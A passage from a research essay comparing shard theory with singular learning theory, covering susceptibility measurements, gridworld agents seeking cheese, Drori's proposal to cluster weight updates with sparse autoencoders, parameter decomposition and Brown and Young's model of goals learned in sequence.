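These results suggest defining a shard relative to a family of contexts, such as all the places where a text starts to repeat itself. A component's response to the family is its average per-token susceptibility over those contexts (Wang and colleagues take the same average over their token types), minus the part that all components share. A shard for that family is the set of components whose responses are strong and have the same sign. By this definition, the five heads of the induction circuit would be a shard for repeated sequences.

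Wang and colleagues use the same logic, though they do not mention shards. They compare their method to genetics, where biologists group genes that become active together across many conditions and infer that the genes share a function.

With this definition, we could answer some of the questions a reader asked Pope and Turner about neurons. The size of a shard is the number of components in it, a component can belong to several shards, and repeated measurements during training would show components joining or leaving. Expression and suppression are also a plausible counterpart to bidding, since some heads raise the chance of a continuation while others lower it. However, the definition needs a threshold for a strong response. Baker and colleagues also warn against comparing the sizes of responses to different data shifts, because the scale of h is arbitrary, so it would be easier to rank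 heads within a shard than to say which of two shards is stronger.

The theory of clusters also helps with a gap in Pope and Turner's definition, which refers to similar reinforcement events without saying what makes them similar. For text, two contexts are similar if the same patterns in the data explain what follows them. This similarity is a property of the data, so it does not rely on anyone's intuition about which contexts belong together. But nobody can calculate the patterns exactly for real text, because that would require the true probability of every continuation. Gordon and colleagues instead infer the patterns from the clusters, which come from the model.

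Some clusters form something like a chain of subshards. In web pages, one cluster contains the bracket that opens a tag, another the tag's name, another its attributes, and others the parts of the closing tag. When a model writes a web page, each piece it produces becomes part of the context for the next, much as the child's crying leads to reaching.

Susceptibilities fit the condition about history less well. A susceptibility depends on the current weights and on the data used to measure it, so two networks with the same weights would have the same shards even if their training differed. This removes an awkward feature of Pope and Turner's definition, but it also removes the claim that reinforcement built the shard. At best, susceptibilities indicate how training on further data would affect the network, and there is some evidence that they can. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning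 from Physical Data*, a transformer learned to generate random grids in which occupied squares form an unbroken path from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would make the paths easier to learn, and the model learned faster when the researchers retrained it with more of these grids.

### Closing a bracket is not a value

The most obvious problem is that all of these patterns are regularities of written text. It would be odd to say that a head that helps to close brackets values closed brackets. Choosing the next token is the only action a language model takes, so if making a closing bracket more likely counted as steering behaviour in the relevant sense, every predictive skill would be a shard, and shard theory would no longer be about values in particular. The contexts also come from text that people wrote, and include nothing like the fictional dilemmas in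 which Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude.

A part's response to data is also weak evidence that it controls behaviour. The child's red-disk detector would respond to red disks even if it had no connection to reaching. In a language model, researchers usually test whether a head matters for a prediction by removing it and measuring how much the loss on that token changes. Baker and colleagues compared the effect of removal with the susceptibility and found almost no correlation. They count this in the method's favour, as a sign that it measures something new. It is also a reason for caution in using susceptibilities to define shards, because the heads that respond most strongly to a family of contexts may not be the ones whose removal would change behaviour there.

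If behaviours that matter for safety are spread over much of a large network, as the critic of phase transitions suspected, heads may be the wrong components for them too. The toy example doesn't rule out that such a behaviour is confined to a few directions that span all the heads, but nobody has a general way to find them.

### Changing the reward or the starting point

In an agent that learns from reward, the natural things to vary are its circumstances and its reward. Elliott and colleagues suggested changing the reward or the distribution of starting states in their paper on regret. Four of the five researchers then developed the method in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the loss with regret and defines susceptibilities for changes in the starting states, the reward, and how the environment responds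 to actions.

Using regret partly answers the objection about steering. In a fixed environment, changing an agent's weights can affect its regret only by changing the agent's actions. A detector that does not influence those actions therefore contributes nothing to the measurement, however strongly it reacts to red disks.

The reward version would come closest to a shard. Suppose the agent earns a small extra payment, h times a bonus, for some event such as touching a certain corner. Write S(w) for the bonus that a policy with weights w collects on average. The best achievable reward changes too, but it is the same for every w and drops out of the covariance. What remains is

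χ = Cov(φ_C, S)

where φ_C is now the rise in regret when the component's weights move. The susceptibility is positive if disturbances that make the agent worse at its task also make it collect more of the bonus, which would suggest that the component normally holds the agent back from the bonus. A negative value would suggest that the component helps the agent to collect it. One could then compare a bonus for the corner with a bonus for the cheese and see whether different components respond.

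No one seems to have published measurements of this kind. Elliott and colleagues measured susceptibilities only to starting states, in the open grid where a mouse learns to find cheese. They discuss extending the method to the reward-based training of language models, but all their experiments are in the grid.

### What the mouse responds to

The components in these experiments were six parts of the network: three blocks of convolutional layers, which process the image, then two further layers and a final layer that chooses the move. For each starting state, Elliott and colleagues measured how the six parts responded when that state became slightly more common.

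In the first phase of training, the mouse moves up or left at random whatever the context, but the susceptibilities already differ between starting states. They are relatively large when the mouse starts below the cheese, to its right, or both, and close to zero for nearly all other starts. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a latent "understanding" of the environment's geometry. But they also report that the mouse can reach the cheese by going up and left only from those starts. A simpler explanation is therefore that a small change in the weights hardly affects regret from other starts, in which case the dependence on context would come from the environment. This is a serious problem for defining shards by shared responses, because an agent that behaves the same way everywhere could then count as having a contextual shard.

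Two small groups of starts were exceptions, standing out although the mouse could not yet succeed from them. In one group the cheese was just to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse was on the left edge, and in the other the cheese was just below the corner and the mouse was on the top edge. Elliott and colleagues guessed that these starts helped the agent learn to find cheese anywhere, so they trained 100 new agents without them. Only 67% had learned to find cheese anywhere by the end of training, compared with 91% of ordinary agents and 89% of agents trained without the corresponding starts in the opposite corner. The two groups contain about 20 of the 14,520 possible states and, by calculation, come up in fewer than one training episode in a thousand.

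For shard theory, this may be the most encouraging result obtained with susceptibilities. It connects a particular set of early experiences with a later behaviour, and Elliott and colleagues tested the connection by removing those experiences. But they did not identify a part of the network that the experiences built.

### Two routines for one policy

Behaviour alone could not show whether the final policy replaced the corner habit of the middle phase or built on it. At the start of the last phase, when the mouse already went straight to the cheese from everywhere, the susceptibilities fell into two clusters. One contained the starts that the corner policy had handled well, with the mouse below the cheese, to its right, or both. The other contained the remaining starts and had large positive values, meaning that more of those starts would make the network's solution more complex. Elliott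 and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simple routine from the middle phase for the easy starts and added a more complex one for the others. The clusters gradually merged during the last phase, though the policy hardly changed.

If that is right, the network contains two contextual routines that produce equally good behaviour, so we could not have found them by watching the mouse. To test this, Elliott and colleagues tried to steer the mouse away from the cheese. They recorded the network's activations with the cheese in its real place and with the cheese mirrored to the other side of the mouse. Then they added increasing amounts of the difference between the two until the mouse's preferred move no longer led to the real cheese. They expected a more specialised routine to resist longer.

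The results support a difference between the routines but not the explanation of where it came from. When the cheese was anywhere in half the levels and in the corner in the rest, the mouse was harder to steer if it started in the directions that the susceptibilities had marked as special. But in 63 of 104 runs, the susceptibilities did not mark the starts directly below and to the right of the cheese. On average, the mouse was also harder to steer from these starts in those runs, by about two-thirds as much as in the other 41. The susceptibilities therefore missed much of the asymmetry. At the end of training, the asymmetry was also larger in agents that had skipped the middle phase (0.30 on the researchers' scale) than in agents that had gone through that phase (0.18). If the routine had been inherited from the middle phase, the asymmetry should have been larger in the agents that had gone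 through it.

Agents also developed special directions when their training gave them no reason to. With the cheese equally likely to be anywhere, 79% of 101 agents treated one or two of the four main directions differently. Which directions they treated differently varied between agents and depended mostly on their random initial weights, but training also had an effect. When the mouse started directly to the right of the cheese in an extra 20% of episodes, that direction became the only special one in 60 of 100 agents, and with an extra 30% in 77, compared with about 15% under even training. Past experience therefore shapes these contextual routines, as shard theory expects. But agents with the same distribution of experience can develop different routines, so a list of past reinforcement events would not be enough to predict them.

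It is also unclear whether either routine is a shard in the sense of wanting something. Both take the mouse to the cheese, so they are two ways of pursuing one goal. Varying the starting state cannot easily separate a corner goal from a cheese goal, because every starting state contains both the corner and the cheese. A bonus for one or the other would separate the two goals more directly. It would also provide some of the connection between reward and structure that Baker's plan in *My hopes for alignment* needed.

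However, the experiment would need finer components. From the middle phase onwards, the convolutional blocks dominate the responses, so any machinery for the corner and any machinery for the cheese are probably in the same three components. Mini and colleagues found their cheese channels by looking within a single layer. Elliott and colleagues point out that one could also replace regret with another quantity, such as the probability of a particular action. Susceptibilities would then measure steering, for example how the chance of turning towards the cheese responds to a change in reward. But they would lose their link to the LLC, and through it to the free energy formula.

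## Definitions of shards and goals that do without singular learning theory

A definition of a shard that doesn't use the free energy formula may not need SLT at all. Jacob Drori proposed such a definition in a short 2025 LessWrong post, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) used the sequence of tasks in an agent's training to predict which goals it would pursue. The paper is about goals and values, so applying it to shards is an interpretation.

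### Clustering the updates

Drori replaces the vague phrases in Pope and Turner's definition with things a researcher could compute. The "contextually activated computations" become directions in parameter space, each of which specifies how far to move every weight relative to the others. The "reinforcement events" become the updates that reinforcement learning makes to the weights, and two updates are similar if they fall in the same cluster. Drori suggests finding the clusters with a sparse autoencoder, because he wants an update to be able to belong to several clusters and suspects that updates are roughly sums of simpler ones.

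A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its inputs from a stock of building blocks, using only a few blocks for each input. In the standard form, which *SAEPO* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns an input x into a list f of mostly zeros, and a decoder turns f into an approximation x̂ of the input:

f = σ(W_enc·(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec·f + b

Here b is an offset, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training minimises

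‖x − x̂‖² + c·S(f)

Each column of W_dec is one building block, and f gives the amount of each block in the input. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the input. The second penalises using many blocks, and S(f) is often the sum of the absolute values in f.

Drori proposes training a sparse autoencoder on updates instead of activations and calling each column of the decoder a shard. The shard's cluster consists of the updates that use that column. Suppose a network has three weights and training produces the updates (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 2). Two columns, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are enough to rebuild all three updates. The last update uses both columns, so it belongs to both clusters.

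This covers the historical half of Pope and Turner's definition well, because every shard comes with a list of the training events that built it, which susceptibilities cannot provide. Two events also count as similar if they change the weights in similar ways, which may differ from what looks similar to a person. For example, Drori's measure might have put Kutasov and colleagues' advice conversations and their dilemmas in one cluster, though nobody has checked.

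The method covers contextual activation less well. Moving the weights in some direction usually changes the output more for some inputs than for others, but the method doesn't require this. The autoencoder makes each column appear in few updates, but this doesn't ensure that the column is active in few situations. For example, a column that appears in only a handful of updates could make an agent turn left slightly more often everywhere. One could check for this by moving the trained network's weights slightly back along the column and recording where its choices change.

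### Three obstacles and a reason for hope

Drori expects three practical problems, all because an update contains a number for every weight. First, storing the updates takes a lot of memory. In a network with a billion weights, an update takes up 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 10,000 updates take up 20 terabytes. Drori suggests recording only some of the weights, or training the autoencoder during the reinforcement learning and keeping only the latest updates. Second, the autoencoder would need 20 trillion parameters to learn 10,000 columns for the same network. A method called L3D reduces this by building each column from much smaller matrices (a low-rank form). Third, it may be impossible to rebuild an update from reasonably few columns, such as the hundred or so commonly used for activations.

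Drori hopes the last problem will not arise, because many people expect reinforcement learning to do little more than strengthen or weaken circuits that a language model already has. He also cites *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) changed 85% or more. Repeating the reinforcement learning on only the weights it had changed produced almost the same model.

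However, an update that changes few weights may still need many columns. An update to 5% of a billion weights contains 50 million numbers, which may follow no common pattern, while an update to every weight could be a multiple of a single column. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes to each weight matrix had, on average, over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so the low-rank columns that would keep the autoencoder small may fit these changes badly.

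Later work traced the sparsity largely to rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step. The training software keeps a precise copy of the weights but runs the network on a rounded copy, where a weight w changes only if the update exceeds roughly |w|/256. Reinforcement learning uses such small steps that about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same cause in a 30-billion-parameter model under five training set-ups. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) still found a contrast with supervised fine-tuning after allowing for the number format, with 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and at most about 19% after supervised fine-tuning. But smaller steps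 could explain much of that contrast too. So Mukherjee and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that a hundred columns will be enough, and the main reason for hope is the idea that training mostly adjusts existing circuits.

### The nearest thing to a test

Nobody seems to have published an implementation of Drori's proposal. The closest work is *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), which used a language model with four billion parameters and 5,000 examples from supervised fine-tuning. For each example, Rosser computed the gradient, the direction in which the weights would move to improve the model on that example. To keep the computation manageable, Rosser took gradients for only 2.2 million weights added to the model and compressed each gradient to 6,800 numbers. Rosser then used a method closely related to sparse autoencoders to break the gradients down into 500 directions, or "atoms".

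Only 43 of the 500 atoms came from examples with even modestly similar original gradients, and Rosser regards most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures. The clearest atoms correspond to kinds of task, such as answering short factual questions, correcting grammar and doing simple arithmetic. Some atoms also control behaviour. For example, moving the weights along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero. The gradients behind this atom were among the least similar of the 43, so similar gradients are not a reliable sign that an atom strongly influences behaviour.

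Rosser's results show that one can group similar training examples without labels and get directions that steer a model. But the training involved no reward, and using bullet points hardly counts as a value. All the gradients also came from one fixed set of weights, so the atoms do not record a history in Drori's sense.

Using gradients may still improve on Drori's version, because an update usually blends many episodes and includes momentum from earlier steps. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) compared gradients with updates in networks that were learning several tasks at once. Directions from the updates were no more informative than random ones, while separate gradients for each task gave informative directions for every task. The paper did not use a sparse autoencoder, which might separate the tasks better, but recording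 a gradient for each episode throughout training would be safer.

Elliott and colleagues' gridworld agent is small enough to try this on. For its roughly 200,000 weights, 10,000 gradients would take about 8 gigabytes, and an autoencoder with 1,000 columns would have about 400 million parameters. One could test whether the corner and the cheese get separate columns. But it might be hard to match the columns between runs. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the weight changes in two language models trained by reinforcement learning were nearly perpendicular in every layer. If that is typical, one would have to match shards by the episodes in their clusters or by their effects on behaviour.

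### Splitting up the finished weights

Drori also mentions methods that look for contextually active directions in a trained network. They split its weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components mattering for any one input. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output on that input unchanged. This requirement enforces contextual activation, which an autoencoder on updates does not.

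*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method in this line. Within months, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called it impractical because it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings, and replaced it with a method that tests random removals. Neither method had been applied to a full language model when Drori wrote his post. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have since decomposed one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method searches for the removals that do the most damage instead of testing random ones, which makes it harder for a bad decomposition to pass. Goodfire, the company where several of them work, reports that editing one component that recognises the eyes of emoticons changed the model's behaviour predictably without retraining.

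Within the attention layers, the components typically spanned several heads. Measuring susceptibilities head by head could miss such components, so measuring them on the learned components might be better.

It is less clear how well the approach works in large models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the method of Bushnaq and colleagues to a single weight matrix in each of three models. To test the components, they gave a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For components from the models with two and eight billion parameters, it picked correctly 20% and 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. With Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each component to a feature in the activations, it picked correctly 62% and 57% of the time. They suggest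 using such components to find what fine-tuning changed in a model, as one would need to do for shards, but leave this for future work.

L3D, the source of Drori's low-rank columns, uses an idea from SLT but none of its theorems, and it never computes an LLC. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) starts from the degeneracy that SLT describes and reasons that a network should have even more free directions if only part of the data matters. L3D therefore looks for directions that matter for some inputs and not others, by breaking down gradients of the difference between two outputs. In small networks with known circuits, it recovered the circuits almost perfectly. In one block of a small language model, it left a 40% error, but many of the directions were easy to interpret, such as one that affects the prediction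 of "you" after "Thank".

### Agents with two goals in sequence

Brown and Young try to predict an agent's behaviour from its training alone, without looking inside the network. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training, usually with a different object as the goal. Some mazes also contained an object that brought no reward. They trained 298 agents in total, with one random seed for each sequence of training. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

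The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Scores ranking the objects for each agent were fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, and they predicted the agent's favourite in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents still pursued features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

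To explain this, Brown and Young describe an agent by ten numbers w, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object has a list φ of ones and zeros that marks its features, and its value to the agent is

v = φ·(S·w)

When the agent's only options are this object and nothing, it reaches the object with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). The matrix S makes some features easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. The model simulates training by changing w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. An extra term with strength τ rewards randomness and keeps the value of the goal from rising above 1/τ. Brown and Young call this method latent policy gradients.

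With no other object in the maze, every step moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ. If a stage lasts long enough, it ends at

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ·S·w) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

This is a projection, which moves w to the nearest point where the goal's value is exactly 1/τ. Training in several stages is then a series of projections, one for each goal.

### A projection by hand

We use only two features, red and cross, and write w as (red, cross). We assume S has no effect, set 1/τ to 1, and start w at (0, 0). The goal is a red cross in one stage of training and a red object whose shape we ignore in the other.

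If the red cross comes first, the values of red and of crosses must add up to 1, and the nearest such point is (0.5, 0.5). The stage with the red object then requires the value of red to be 1, so the agent ends at (1, 0.5) and values crosses as well as red.

If the red object comes first, the agent moves to (1, 0). A red cross already has a value of 1 at this point, so training on it changes nothing. The agent ends up placing no value on crosses, even though it has had the same two stages of training.

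Psychologists call this effect blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone. Similarly, the agent in the example gets plenty of reward for reaching crosses but forms no cross shard, because its liking for red already takes it there. A list of rewards would therefore be a poor guide to its shards. Drori's list of updates would be a better one, because it would contain nothing from that stage.

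The order matters here because both goals are red. If the goals had no feature in common, and S did not mix features, neither stage would affect the other's values. Likewise, reversing the stages often changed the preferences of Brown and Young's trained agents considerably when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they did not.

### How good were the predictions?

The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all the agents. The table compares it with simpler versions. The error measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, and the last column shows how often a model correctly predicted the agent's favourite when the agent clearly had one.

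| Model | Error | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Same model, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | – |

The full model does well, since no model that adds up separate values for features could have got the error below 0.125 on these data. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted agents with two stages much better than chance. However, its accuracy fell to 79.0% in a comparison that left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so part of its success comes from predicting those episodes.

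An agent's earlier training clearly matters, but the order of the stages adds little to the accuracy. This may be partly because order could rarely have an effect, since only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents that trained without a second object had goals that shared exactly one feature. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not fully capture the effects of order. There is a wider dispute about how much weight a definition of a shard should give to order.

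This is probably the closest anyone has come to predicting learned values from past reinforcement, as Udell hoped to do. But the model needs data from many similar agents before it can predict a new one, and Brown and Young chose its features themselves. It also leaves out most of what shard theorists mean by context, because in the model a cross adds the same value in every maze. The network that Mini and colleagues studied, by contrast, was more likely to go for cheese that was nearby.

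### What singular learning theory adds

| Proposal | Is training history part of the definition? | Are the parts found or chosen? | What have researchers measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shard is what a phase transition adds | Yes, through the phases the network passes through | Neither, since a phase covers the whole network | Regret and the LLC in a small agent |
| A shard is a set of components with similar susceptibilities | No, only the current weights and the data used to measure them | Chosen, usually as heads or layers | Responses to text in language models and to starting states in a small agent |
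| Drori: a shard is a direction shared by many updates | Yes, through the recorded updates | Found, though researchers choose how many to look for | Nothing on updates from reward |
| Brown and Young: a goal is a set of values for features | Yes, through the sequence of goals | Chosen, as colours and shapes, with no link to parts of the network | The preferences of 298 agents |

A definition of a shard can include history and identify its parts without SLT. Drori's definition fits Pope and Turner's wording better than susceptibilities do on both points. But nobody has tried Drori's definition, whereas the SLT proposals at least come with measurements from an agent that learned from reward.

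SLT has more to offer in explaining why training produces one value and not another. An autoencoder could show that an agent has a corner shard, but not why the agent learned to go to the corner before it learned to go to the cheese. Brown and Young's model doesn't explain why shape has a stronger pull than colour either, because it fits that difference to the data through S. The free energy formula suggests that if following shapes and following colours bring the same reward, the posterior should favour whichever has the lower LLC. To test this, one could train some agents in mazes where only shape identifies the goal and others in mazes where only colour does, then compare their LLCs. If the agents that follow shapes have the lower LLC, SLT would explain the preference for shape that Brown and Young had to fit.

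## The objection that the two theories describe different things

Each proposal so far pairs a shard with some object from SLT. A critic could reply that no such pairing can work, because a shard is a different kind of thing from anything in SLT.

| | What it consists of | Can one network have several at once? | Does its definition refer to training history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard | Computations that steer behaviour in certain contexts | Yes, and they compete and combine | Yes, to similar past reinforcement events |
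| Phase | A region of parameter space around one kind of solution | No, although the posterior can cover several | No |
| Component | A chosen subset of the weights | Yes | No |
| Pattern in the data | A regularity that makes some outputs likely after some inputs | Yes, a network can learn many | No |
| Direction in the response matrix | A weighted combination of components that respond together when the data shifts | Yes, up to one per component | No, only to the current weights and the data used for measuring |

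Baker and colleagues looked for the main patterns in the response matrix, a table of susceptibilities. *Patterning* presents susceptibilities as the tool that connects data to structure, so a pattern in the data, a component and a direction in the matrix fit together well. But only the definition of a shard requires it to have formed in a particular way.

### Shuffling the record

In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang separates shard theory into claims that people can accept or reject one at a time. He fully accepts the claim that the dynamics of training, and not just the pressure to earn reward, determine how an agent behaves. The starting weights, the way the agent explores and assigns credit, and the curriculum it follows also matter.

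The posterior for reinforcement learning leaves most of this out. It depends on the data only through the empirical regret Gₙ(w) of each candidate policy w, which is an average over the recorded trajectories. Each term in the average uses only one trajectory and the policy that produced it. The order of the terms doesn't affect the average, so shuffling the record changes neither Gₙ(w) nor the posterior.

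Suppose the record holds 1,000 episodes with the cheese in the corner and 1,000 with the cheese anywhere. If one Bayesian learner starts with the corner episodes and another starts with the others, their posteriors will differ halfway through but be identical at the end. If a shard is what a phase transition adds, the two learners could have gained different shards on the way to the same final posterior.

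By contrast, what a trained network learns depends on the order of its training. In Brown and Young's projection model, reversing two stages of training changed the agent's final values. The image classifiers that inspired Garrett Baker's experiment never fully recovered if they were trained on blurred pictures for too long at the start.

### Experience that the agent collects itself

A defender of SLT can answer that history determines what goes into the record. Elliott and colleagues allow the trajectories to come from any list of policies, but say that the natural source is the training run. If a mouse develops an early habit of going to the corner, the record will mostly contain trips to the corner. Shard theorists describe a similar feedback between shards. For example, a person's wish to be healthy may keep them out of sweet shops, which gives their desire for sweets fewer chances to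 be reinforced.

This reply is weak because the formula reweights each trajectory to cancel the influence of the policy that collected it. On average, Gₙ(w) equals the candidate's true regret, and the LLC depends only on the true regret. With enough trajectories of every kind, data from a mouse with a corner habit would give nearly the same posterior as data from a mouse without one.

A small record does carry some information about the agent's habit, but it can shift the posterior in the wrong direction. In an invented task, going to the corner has a regret of 0.5, going to the cheese has 0, and going to a dead end has 1. The agent goes to the corner 98% of the time and to each of the other places 1% of the time. There is a 36% chance that its first 50 episodes are all trips to the corner. If they are, the estimated regret of always going to the corner is about 0.51, while the estimates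 for always going to the cheese and always going to the dead end are both 0, because the record contains no trips to either. The posterior therefore moves away from the habit and towards whatever the agent has not tried. If the corner gives any reward, a basic policy-gradient learner would respond to the same 50 episodes by going there more often. An even simpler learner, which initially assumes that no route gives a reward and always picks the one with the highest estimate, would repeat the first rewarding route forever.

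The theory also has a gap. Elliott and colleagues state their theorem for independent trajectories, but in a real training run, early trajectories shape the policies that collect later ones. The defender's reply relies on this dependence.

### What the final weights preserve

In practice, researchers estimate SLT's quantities around one trained network. *Math for AI safety* stresses that researchers measure the LLC at the solution training reached, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* builds its local Bayesian model around a point on the training trajectory. If training in a different order leads to different weights, the estimates can differ too.

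So the estimates do depend on the path training took, but only through where it ended. They can miss shards that an agent still has, as one of Lang's examples shows. If someone replaces the agent's reward with a function that is always zero, the weights stop changing under some algorithms, and the agent behaves exactly as before. It still has its shards, because the definition requires only that their computations led to reward in the past.

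Under the new reward, however, every policy has zero regret. The regret landscape is flat, so the LLC and all the susceptibilities are 0, even though the mouse still heads for the corner. Measuring with the old reward would solve this, but the researcher would then need to know the old reward, which is part of the history that the SLT definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Path dependence or simplicity

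One commentator sums up shard theory's contribution as an emphasis on path dependence, where others assume a bias towards simplicity, and on messy heuristics, where others assume neatly organised goals. On this view, the interesting scientific question is to what extent reinforcement learning is path-dependent.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* explains that if path dependence is low, one can predict the outcome of training from a prior and the data, ignoring the details of the process. If it is high, a feature that forms early can "screen off" later ones, because the network no longer needs another feature to do the same job. SLT's posterior fits the low path dependence case, while shard theory fits the high one.

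Elliott and colleagues also use the term "screening", but they mean that the posterior can concentrate on a simpler policy while data is limited, even though a better policy exists. The mouse's corner habit could therefore persist either because it formed first or because it is simple. Their gridworld can't distinguish between these explanations, since the simpler policies also came first.

Evidence from other networks is mixed. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. Under one, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the other, it is valid if the brackets nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. But on strings such as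 "))((", where the counts match and the nesting is wrong, networks with two or three layers could follow either rule, depending on their settings and random seed.

Both rules fit the data here, so something else determined which one a network learned. Simplicity probably played a part, because weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made the networks more consistent. But weight decay favoured nesting in networks with two layers and counting in networks with one or three, so which rule is simpler seems to depend on the architecture. Simplicity also does not explain why the random seed mattered.

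Language models look less path-dependent, at least on a coarse measure. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared three runs at each of two model sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, with different starting weights and data orders. The kinds of text that contributed most and least to learning changed in broadly the same way across runs, except in one run where learning failed. However, the runs could still differ in the particular representations they learned.

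Agreement between random seeds also doesn't show that deliberate changes to training would have no effect. Suppose only one random start in a quadrillion leads to a particular outcome. Selecting that outcome takes about 50 bits, and a brief change to the training procedure might easily supply them.

Besides, shard theory is mostly about agents that learn from reward. An agent's behaviour determines what it experiences next, whereas a model that learns to predict a fixed body of text has no influence over what it reads. The few results on such agents suggest that starting weights matter more than the order of training. In the open grid, which directions an agent treated as special depended mostly on its initial weights. Brown and Young's predictions were only slightly worse when their model left out the order of the stages. Both results come from small agents in simple mazes, where early habits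 may have few chances to keep an agent from later experiences.

### Parts that exist side by side

Lang compares an agent's learned behaviour to a forest. Computations that lead towards the same kind of reward form one tree, and each tree is a shard. An agent can have several shards at once, but a network is in only one phase at a time, because its weights have one setting and that setting lies in one phase. The next phase may use a different algorithm altogether. A child with a lollipop shard and a milk shard would be in a single phase, which does not distinguish the two shards.

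Some of Li and colleagues' networks seem to contain both old and new circuits. A few one-layer networks judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. On familiar strings this rule would be right only 75% of the time, but the networks scored at least 99%, so they must have been doing something else there. Other one-layer networks passed through a similar stage during training. Li and colleagues suggest that an early circuit survived and that the networks learned to suppress it, but only on strings like those in training. This is much like a shard that is active in one context and not in another, although the training involved no reward. It happened only in networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove leftover circuits.

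SLT can describe such a network if we measure its parts separately. For example, a network might have two weights, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)². Starting from zero loss, moving either weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01. Moving both by 0.1 in the same direction raises it by 0.04, but moving them by the same amount in opposite directions doesn't raise it. Each weight has an LLC of 1/2 when the other stays fixed. Together they also have an LLC of 1/2, not 1, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other. The measurements show that both parts matter and that they interact.

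*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* applies this idea to Pythia-1B, a language model with 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 other blocks). The researchers removed and restored components to find which ones the model uses to close brackets, then measured the loss landscape around each component. At the end of training, the LLC estimates and the effects of removal ranked the components similarly, with a correlation of 0.64. This was far better agreement than Baker and colleagues found for susceptibilities.

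The eight heads in the first layer were partly redundant. Removing all of them together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately, and their joint LLC estimate was 5.8% lower than the sum of their separate estimates. For pairs of components, a measure of interaction in the loss landscape correlated only weakly with how their removals interacted (0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.05 for control pairs).

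Measurements on components can detect parts that coexist, but they are less good at following one part through training. Changes in how steeply the loss rises around a component had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. The correlation was still 0.50 when the median removal effect across all components replaced the component's own, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared. On natural text with brackets, the final correlation also fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

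They also found that the bracket components, as they gained influence, mostly became stronger in directions that the data already constrained. This finding is more awkward for shard theory because the LLC does not measure this kind of growth. A loss of 9w² is steeper than a loss of w², but both have an LLC of 1/2. If reinforcement mainly strengthens existing computations, as Pope and Turner suppose, a shard could become much stronger with no change in its LLC.

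### Does the formula apply at finite data?

Even if the concepts can be made to match, SLT's formulas may not describe real networks. Dmitry Vaintrob argues this in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that for any fixed network, the theory becomes exact for a Bayesian learner as the number of examples goes to infinity. But guaranteeing that the formulas are accurate might take a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of parameters, which is more data than anyone will ever have.

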